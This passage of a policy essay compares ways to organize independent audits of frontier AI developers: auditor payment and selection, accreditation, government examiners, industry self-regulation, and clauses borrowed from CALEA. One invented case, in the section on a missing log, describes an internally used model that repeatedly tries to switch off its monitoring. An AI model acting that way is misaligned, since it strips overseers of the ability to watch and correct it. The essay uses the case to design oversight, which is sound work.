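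The protection weakens toward the end of the term if the developer can renew the contract. Banning renewal solves that problem, but then the auditor leaves just as it has come to understand the company, and its replacement may spend months learning where everything is. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, supported compulsory rotation of auditors in 2002, but Congress did not adopt it.

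Gujarat's three-year limit set only a maximum. A plant could not keep a lenient auditor for more than three years, but it could drop a strict one after the first. A useful term needs a minimum as well. Even then, the auditor may want to please its next client, so a nonrenewable term does little to stop developers from selecting lenient auditors if all six talk to one another and the next one can choose.

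### Who else could pay

METR's refusal to take developers' money removes one conflict of interest. AVERI, Brundage's institute, also refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, although it accepts free use of models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and others, according to MINT Research. The exception is reasonable, because an evaluator would otherwise have to pay a company to test its product. But free use still has value, and the developer can withdraw it.

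An organization that refuses developers' money has to get it elsewhere, often from donors, who have opinions of their own. Curi reports that some evaluators, including people at METR, have been criticized for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good possible and has long worried about AI catastrophe. A critic could suspect them of being too alarmed, just as another could suspect a developer's chosen auditor of being too relaxed. Donations could cover a few audits at $1 million each, but probably not several years of continuous monitoring at every developer.

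Developers could pay into a pooled fund, from which a separate body pays the auditors. If six developers each contributed $2 million a year, one that left in anger would reduce the $12 million fund by a sixth. This would hurt every auditor a little instead of taking away one auditor's entire fee. The developers could still agree to cut the fund together. A formula that fixed their contributions several years in advance would make that harder, and a legal duty to pay would make it harder still.

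In nineteenth-century Germany, steam boiler owners formed associations to inspect their boilers, and these grew into the TÜV companies that now test cars and machinery. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* recommends the TÜV model for AI and wants trusted institutions in place before the first disaster. But boiler owners had a strong reason to want strict inspectors because an explosion would hurt them directly, while an AI developer may bear only a small part of the harm its model does to strangers.

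AI Frontiers instead proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance, so that the insurer risks its own capital if it judges a developer too leniently. This improves on an auditor who loses nothing by being wrong. But insurers also compete for customers. And an insurer with $5 billion has little financial reason to distinguish between a $20 billion accident and a $200 billion one, because either would ruin it.

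### Assignment by someone else

None of these payment schemes determines who picks the auditor. If the developer can choose which auditor the pooled fund pays, a lenient auditor still gets more work. In an exchange on X that MINT Research describes, Brundage raised the possibility of pooled funding and of a rule that "auditees can pay but not select". The rule would stop developers from choosing their own auditors, and if the fee were set in advance, it would matter much less that the developer paid it.

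A state agency or a nonprofit could assign each developer an auditor from a list of qualified auditors. Connecticut's new pilot program allows for up to five verification organizations, and even a list that short could support a random draw. The draw would exclude any auditor with shares in the developer or a recent job there. The agency or nonprofit would need protection from lobbying by the developers, and probably a public overseer.

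Choosing the auditor by lot works less well the fewer qualified auditors there are. If five firms are on the list and conflicts rule out three, the developer has an even chance of getting either of the other two and can try to win favor with both. The remedy is more qualified auditors, but adding them takes time. Even with only two eligible firms, neither can guarantee itself the work by being lenient.

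### The developers' case for choosing

Developers have serious reasons to want to pick their own auditors. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, supports outside assessments "where appropriate" and says they should be rigorous, secure and suited to their purpose. It also says few outside organizations can do this work. A developer forced to accept an auditor it doesn't know might hand its secrets to a firm that cannot protect them, waste weeks explaining basic facts, and delay a release while the auditor catches up.

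Confidentiality is the strongest of these reasons. An auditor who also works for a rival could carry know-how between the two developers without meaning to. This justifies a right to object to particular auditors, which is much narrower than a right to choose one. If five firms are ranked from 1, the most lenient, to 5, the strictest, a developer that can choose freely will pick firm 1, while a random draw gives an average of 3. If the developer can first reject any two firms, it will reject the two strictest, and the average falls to 2. That is a large loss of strictness, so the developer should have to justify its objections to the body that runs the draw. The body should accept an objection based on an auditor's contract with a rival, but not one based on a history of harsh reports.

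Technology can also reduce how much a developer has to reveal. In the summer of 2026, AVERI tested one of Google's smaller Gemini models inside a sealed computing environment that hid AVERI's questions from Google and the model's weights from AVERI. According to MINT Research, some of Google's code remained closed to inspection, and Google's own services helped verify that the environment was secure, so AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent. Although the test fit on a single chip and covered a model rather than a whole company, it weakens the argument that an evaluator must be someone the developer already trusts with everything.

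Qualified auditors are scarce, and the Frontier Model Forum says there are no technical standards for testing what frontier models can do, which makes different assessors' work hard to compare. A developer may well know better than a state agency which auditors are good at finding hidden flaws in a model, but it could use the same knowledge to choose a bad one. An expert panel, advised by developers, could decide which auditors are qualified for which kinds of work, and the auditor could then be drawn by lot from those. The most knowledgeable people work for rival developers, and Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese companies review one another's models. Rivals would have little reason to be lenient, but good reasons to exaggerate faults and copy ideas.

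Speed is the weakest reason. A draw before every release would be slow, but a developer could draw an auditor once and keep it for three years. The auditor would already know the company when a new model was ready, and nobody would have to negotiate a contract in the final week. In the Gemini test, the main costs were the legal agreements and code review, and computing added less than 5 percent. Standard contracts would therefore save time and prevent developers from bargaining for favorable terms.

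None of these arrangements will exist by December 31, when the six companies are due to hire their first auditors. The developers will therefore choose their own auditors, and an honest developer has no way to prove that it didn't choose a lenient firm. It can still give up the power to punish the firm afterwards by signing for three years, paying each year's fee in advance and letting the auditor publicly explain why if the engagement ends.

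## Five ways to organize outside audits, tested on three cases

A developer that signs its auditor for three years and pays in advance gives up one way to punish the auditor for unfavorable findings. But the accord is voluntary, so the developer can still choose not to be audited, and nobody outside the company checks the auditor's work. Most proposals for filling these gaps follow one of five designs. The developer can hire its own auditor, Congress can copy CALEA, a public body can accredit private auditors, government staff can conduct the audits, or the industry can regulate itself under a statute.

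### The developer hires its own auditor

The accord uses this design, and speed is the best argument for it. The six companies are due to have auditors about three months after signing, whereas Illinois gave developers about eighteen months to prepare for its compulsory audits. Since nobody has written a good standard for these audits, six companies trying six approaches may also learn more in a year than a legislature would. A developer will probably be more open with an auditor it trusts, and the developer can drop an approach that isn't working without waiting for Congress.

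### Congress copies CALEA

Congress could instead give developers a duty like the one CALEA gives carriers. Every frontier developer would have to undergo a yearly audit, could hire any firm it liked, and would answer to a federal agency if the audit was late or inadequate. As under CALEA, the agency would not vet the outside firms, and industry would write the technical standards, which others could challenge by petition.

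This would turn the accord's promise into a legal duty and change little else. The agency could be small, since it would supervise about six companies and no auditors. New audit firms could start work without waiting for a license, which matters while so few exist. After a failure, the agency would know which company to pursue.

### Accredited private auditors

Brundage and colleagues want their nonprofit "auditor of auditors" to be able to revoke an auditor's accreditation. The government would give final approval to the nonprofit's standards, but the nonprofit would be free to change its methods as fast as the companies change theirs. Accreditation would have tiers and specialties, so a firm could qualify to assess biological risks without qualifying to inspect a developer's computer security. Hadfield's licensed overseers would work in a similar way. Fathom calls firms of this kind independent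 verification organizations.

Dean Ball, a former White House AI policy official, argued for private auditors over government ones in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. He wrote that the work needs people whom government salaries can't attract, large amounts of computing power bought quickly, and new techniques such as continuous audits assisted by AI. Foreign governments might also accept a private body's report more readily than a US agency's, which could spare developers some duplicate regulation. In Ball's version, a federal agency or council licenses the auditors. One might cover cyberattacks, another biology, and a third the use of AI to build better AI.

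Ball would regulate the company more than its individual models. Developers make many models, and the computing power needed to reach a given ability keeps falling. Future models may change every day or differ for every user, so it would soon be unclear which model a rule about "the model" covered.

Ball concedes that the auditors would at first mostly check developers against safety frameworks the developers had written themselves. He replies that developers are best placed to write good frameworks, that only experience will improve them, and that there isn't much time. This is a fair answer for the first year or two, but after that somebody needs the power to replace a weak framework. Ball also disclosed that he was about to join OpenAI and is affiliated with Fathom. He co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* too, so his support and that paper's are not independent.

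### Government examiners

Government examiners have access to classified intelligence and don't need to win the developer's next contract. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, adds that private assessors are useful when a government has too many companies to examine itself, as the US government does with its cloud-computing suppliers. There are only about five frontier labs, so Khan argues that government staff might be able to start sooner than a private industry built from nothing, and would be easier to keep independent.

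Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, created a limited version of this design by telling several agencies to draw up a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. A classified process measures the model's hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides whether those abilities make it a "covered frontier model". The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), states that nothing in this part of it authorizes a compulsory license.

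Developers have had less choice in practice. In the following two months, the Commerce Department's ban on foreign users kept Anthropic's frontier models offline for 19 days, and OpenAI spent two weeks on a restricted release of GPT-5.6. De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) suggests that the companies probably expected resisting to hurt them more than complying. Ball saw this as an unofficial licensing system whose requirements nobody knew, including the officials running it.

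The White House decided not to publish the framework (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). In September a coalition of policy advocates asked Trump to release it, in a letter published by ARI (2026). Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed test of hacking skills could teach people to hack. But De Mooy points out that export-control rules have long published their thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. She wants the same arrangement for AI, with a maximum review period, written reasons, an appeal and yearly statistics on the results.

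OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint dated the same day as the order, would require the most capable models to be tested before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would do the testing once it had enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. The blueprint also includes elements of other designs. Developers would hire a third party to audit them every year, and CAISI would certify outside firms to do separate technical assessments.

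If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Suppose CAISI has three teams that each need 30 days per model, and six developers each submit eight models a year. The teams can finish about 36 of the 48, so developers can release the other 12 without a completed evaluation. Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. She also describes a proposal from Anthropic, published eight days after OpenAI's, that would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

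CAISI was poorly prepared for either job when Ball wrote in June. Officials had fired its new director within days of hiring him, and its remaining staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the preceding crisis.

### An industry body with legal powers

In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026), a law student at Harvard, proposes a body modeled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA's members pay for it, and it writes rules for them and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. Thomas would have Congress create an agency like the SEC for AI, require large developers to join the Frontier Model Forum, and let the forum write binding rules. Each developer would have a seat on the forum's board, alongside independent directors.

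The main attraction is that every developer would have to follow the same rule. Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models partly because it saw little sense in keeping one on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". Rivals that agree on safety rules among themselves also risk breaking antitrust law, and a statute could remove that risk. The rules could also keep up with the technology. FINRA's minor rule changes, for example, take effect on publication, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them.

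But FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen, so a few powerful companies could easily dominate it. Thomas argues that a dozen companies are also easier for the public and the agency to watch, and he wants strong independent directors and an agency willing to intervene. Even so, this design needs a stronger supervisor than the others do, because the companies that strict rules would hurt help write the rules.

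### A stolen account

The five designs differ most in who can act when something goes wrong. The table compares them on three invented cases. Victims can also try to sue under any design.

| Design | Auditor's account stolen | Disaster after a clean audit | Developer withholds a log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer hires its own auditor | Developer can dismiss or sue the auditor | No regulator under the accord | Auditor can complain to the board or resign |
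| Copy of CALEA | Agency can fine the developer, but not the auditor | Agency can act if the law requires working safeguards | Agency can act if the audit duty covers records |
| Accredited auditors | Overseer can suspend the auditor everywhere | Overseer can reopen the audit and revoke accreditation | Overseer can bar auditors from passing the developer |
| Government examiners | Agency can discipline its own staff | Government can withdraw the model if the law allows | Government can demand the log if the law allows |
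| Industry body | Body can discipline the developer and change its rules | Body can suspend the model | Body can suspend a developer that refuses |

In the first case, an audit firm finishes a month's work at a developer, but nobody closes one of the firm's accounts on the developer's system. Three weeks later, a thief gets the password from an engineer at the firm and copies the weights of an unreleased model. The developer should have closed the account, and the auditor should have protected the password. The developer's security staff will probably notice first, when they check who has been using the system.

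Suppose the audit firm also works for two other developers, whose models could also be at risk. Under the accord, the first developer doesn't have to warn them and may be too embarrassed to do so. An agency enforcing a copy of CALEA could fine the first developer, but the audit firm could keep working for the other two. An overseer of accredited auditors could suspend the firm at all three. If the firm audited half the industry, though, suspending it would stop all of those audits, so the overseer should also be able to ban the firm's remote access without suspending it.

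A government examiner could lose a password too, and if one agency tested every developer's models, a single theft might expose all of them. The executive order calls for protection against insiders and hackers, but it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the United States, so a developer would have trouble recovering its losses. An industry body could quickly tighten the rules on old accounts for every developer. But if the stolen account belonged to one of the body's own examiners, the supervising agency would have to investigate, because the body could hardly investigate itself.

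The liability cap in the audit firm's contract would leave the developer with most of the loss. People harmed by the thief's use of the model might get nothing unless they could prove that somebody was careless. An overseer could require accredited auditors to carry insurance, which would at least ensure that a careless auditor could pay something.

### A clean audit before a disaster

In March an auditor reports that a model's safeguards stop it from helping with attacks on industrial equipment. In September criminals use the model to shut down a city's water supply for four days.

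Everybody finds out about the water, but they don't learn whether the March audit was careless or unlucky. Someone would have to reopen the audit to determine that, using the auditor's notes and the model as it was in March. Neither the accord nor a system copied from CALEA gives anyone that job. The city's lawyers might get the notes through a lawsuit, but that could take years.

A law that copied CALEA literally could leave neither the developer nor the auditor accountable. If the law required only an audit, the developer would have complied by having one. If it also copied CALEA's safe harbor for companies that follow an industry standard, the developer might have qualified for that too. The auditor would have owed the agency nothing. To prevent this, an AI law would need to give developers a duty as definite as the carrier's, such as a duty to keep particular safeguards working.

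An overseer of accredited auditors could reopen the audit and revoke the auditor's accreditation. Thomas objects that an overseer judging auditors by their results would have to run its own tests and so duplicate their work. But it could repeat only a sample of the tests, as in the Gujarat experiment, and still catch auditors who had skipped tests.

Who pays for a disaster depends partly on what developers get for being certified. Ball suggests that certified developers could get protection from lawsuits, but then the city might have to pay for the damage itself. OpenAI's blueprint opposes "blanket safe harbors". Khan calls this "a stance rather than a standard", since it doesn't specify how much care a developer must take or who may sue.

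Under the executive order, the public might never learn whether government testers had warned the developer, because the assessment is classified. OpenAI's plan would give the city's lawyers more evidence, since the developer would have to publish CAISI's findings. Anthropic's plan would let the government withdraw the model, which could prevent a second attack. However, officials who had passed the model in the spring would have a reason to defend their decision in the fall.

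An industry body could suspend the model quickly. Its board would include the developer's rivals, who might be harsh because they wanted the developer's customers or lenient because they could face suspension next. The supervising agency would need the power to act on its own.

### A missing log

A model used only by a developer's staff repeatedly tries to switch off its monitoring, and the monitoring system logs the attempts. The auditor asks for all records of such attempts, but the developer leaves this log out.

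If the auditor knows the log exists, it needs someone who can enforce its request. Unlike the police, it has no court order, so a law modeled on CALEA would help only if Congress added a duty to hand over records. Congress would also need to raise the penalty. CALEA's maximum is $10,000 a day after a court order, so a developer could withhold the log for another 100 days for $1 million.

Without going to court, an overseer could forbid every accredited auditor from passing a developer that withheld relevant records, so the developer would gain nothing by changing auditors.

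Government testing before release would probably miss the log, because the executive order gives the government access to models but not to a company's monitoring records. OpenAI's blueprint does better, because its certified assessors would examine the models that developers use internally and how developers monitor them. An industry body could also demand the log and suspend a developer that refused. The developer could reasonably object that its rivals on the board would learn how its systems work, so only the body's independent staff should see the log.

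These powers are of little use if the auditor doesn't know the log exists. An engineer at the developer may have to reveal it, and she would need legal protection. Khan thinks this protection would be among the easiest parts of OpenAI's blueprint to turn into law, because Congress could copy other statutes, including California's SB 53. But the blueprint protects employees who report "severe risks" and doesn't define the term. The engineer should be able to find out whether she would be protected for reporting the log before she risks her job.

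When a company hides a log, no one outside the company is hurt until the model does harm. The law therefore has to penalize companies for withholding logs, whether or not harm follows.

### What nine industries do

No single design handles all three cases well, so dividing the work may be better. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines how eight American audit systems and one European system divide it. The systems cover aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings, online platforms and three kinds of cybersecurity.

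Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing under four conditions: the audit involved sensitive information, checking the company's claims was costly, the risk was uncertain, and a failure could seriously harm outsiders. They also did more where a few companies dominated the market, since there were fewer audits to do. For example, government staff are heavily involved in approving aircraft, while private firms collect and judge the evidence on radio devices and are themselves assessed by the government. Stein and colleagues estimate that about eight full-time officials do this work for radio devices, compared with about 1,800 for aviation.

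The study did not cover wiretaps. Applying its four conditions to them, and to frontier AI as it stands in late 2026, gives roughly the following result:

| Condition | Wiretaps | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive information | High, because a list of targets can ruin investigations | High for weights and dangerous tests; lower for most company procedures |
| Costly verification | Low if the police receive too little; higher if they receive too much | High for a model's safety; lower for whether staff followed procedures |
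| Uncertain risk | Fairly low, because wiretapping is an old practice | High, because abilities change faster than tests |
| Harm to outsiders | Usually limited, but grave for an exposed informant | Possibly catastrophic, though experts disagree |

Wiretaps clearly meet only the first condition, which helps explain why the FCC left trusted third parties to the carriers, though it doesn't prove the FCC was right. Salt Typhoon is a reason to rate both the uncertainty and the possible harm higher. Under the study's reasoning, those higher ratings would mean that these firms need more government involvement than they have ever had.

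Frontier AI meets all four conditions for some of the work. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in testing critical risks when the tests need sensitive information or access to a model's inner workings. Government-appointed experts could also do this. Private auditors under public oversight could check company procedures and most security, and run standard tests that don't need access to the model's inner workings. In several of the industries, private auditors took over more of the work as public bodies learned how to do it and wrote clearer guidelines.

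The study is better at showing how industries divide the work than at showing which division is best. It doesn't measure whether the audits succeed, and it uses rough proxies, such as the number of news results for public concern and salaries for the rarity of a skill. It also describes information about radio devices as less sensitive in the main text but rates it highly sensitive in an appendix. Its average score for advanced AI ranges from 1.7 to 2.86 out of 3, or from just above the score for credit ratings to above the score for nuclear cybersecurity. The case for public involvement therefore depends mostly on the four conditions, which are sensible on their own, rather than on the scores.

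Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body would need hundreds of staff in a country like the United States if the risks stay high. Khan reports that a draft House bill implies a budget of about $100 million a year for CAISI. Paying 200 specialists $300,000 each would take $60 million, leaving $40 million for secure computers and everything else. That looks feasible, but the best candidates may earn several times as much at a developer. The government would need to hire fewer people if its staff ran only the most sensitive tests.

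### Clauses worth keeping from CALEA

An audit law could keep six of CALEA's ideas with small changes:

1. A frontier developer must be ready for an audit at any time and must undergo one every year, even if no technical standard exists yet.
2. A developer may hire others to run its tests, its safeguards or the system through which auditors get access. It remains responsible for their work.
3. Nobody may open a session with a restricted model or record without written authority in the audit plan and the approval of a named employee. The employee may refuse only for a security reason listed in the plan and must put the reason in writing.
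4. The developer must keep a signed record of every session, including any it did not authorize.
5. The developer must file a security plan and update it within 90 days of a merger or a change in its procedures.
6. A developer that follows a current published standard meets the technical duty that the standard covers. Anyone may petition the agency to replace a weak standard, and every standard expires after a year unless the agency renews it.

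The third clause needs the most care, because an employee with a general right of approval could block an embarrassing test. The list of permitted reasons for refusing therefore matters as much as the approval itself.

### Clauses to add

CALEA has little to offer on the auditor's own conduct, because the FCC left that to the carriers. An audit law would need at least nine further clauses:

1. The auditor chooses its methods and is responsible for its conclusions. The developer may correct factual errors in writing but may not direct the work.
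2. Only an accredited auditor may sign an audit. The overseer must repeat a random sample of audits and may suspend an auditor at every developer at once. A change of ownership suspends accreditation until the overseer approves the new owner.
3. The overseer draws each auditor by lot from the qualified firms, for a fixed term. The developer may object only because of a conflict of interest or a specific security problem.
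4. The developer must preserve and hand over every record the audit plan covers. If it considers a record too sensitive, an independent examiner decides within ten days. No auditor may pass a developer that still refuses.
5. An auditor's access ends automatically when its work does. Anyone who discovers a theft of weights or passwords must tell the overseer within 24 hours, and the overseer must warn the auditor's other clients.
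6. Public examiners carry out the tests that need classified information or direct access to the weights. They publish the kinds of ability that lead to a test, finish within 30 days and give written reasons. They may take one short extension, and the developer may appeal.
7. The full report goes to the overseer and a summary goes to the public. The summary states what the auditor could not check.
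8. A developer may not punish an employee for reporting a hidden record or any other breach of these clauses.
9. A clean audit is evidence of care, but it does not protect a developer from lawsuits. The penalty for withholding records rises with the developer's revenue.

These clauses leave open whether public examiners may stop a release. Anthropic would allow it and OpenAI would not. Publishing a warning is probably enough for most risks, because customers can avoid the model and victims can sue. But Khan points out that a lawsuit cannot undo a catastrophe, which justifies a power to delay the release of models with a few kinds of ability, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon. Anthropic's 19-day shutdown shows how much an unexplained decision can harm a company and its customers, so the power should expire after a few weeks unless a court extends it.

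Developers could adopt some of this by contract without waiting for Congress. A contract signed in December 2026 could end the auditor's access automatically, require both sides to report thefts, send disputes over records to an independent examiner and let the auditor publish a list of refusals. It could not create an overseer with power over every auditor, and it would not stop a competitor from signing a weaker contract.
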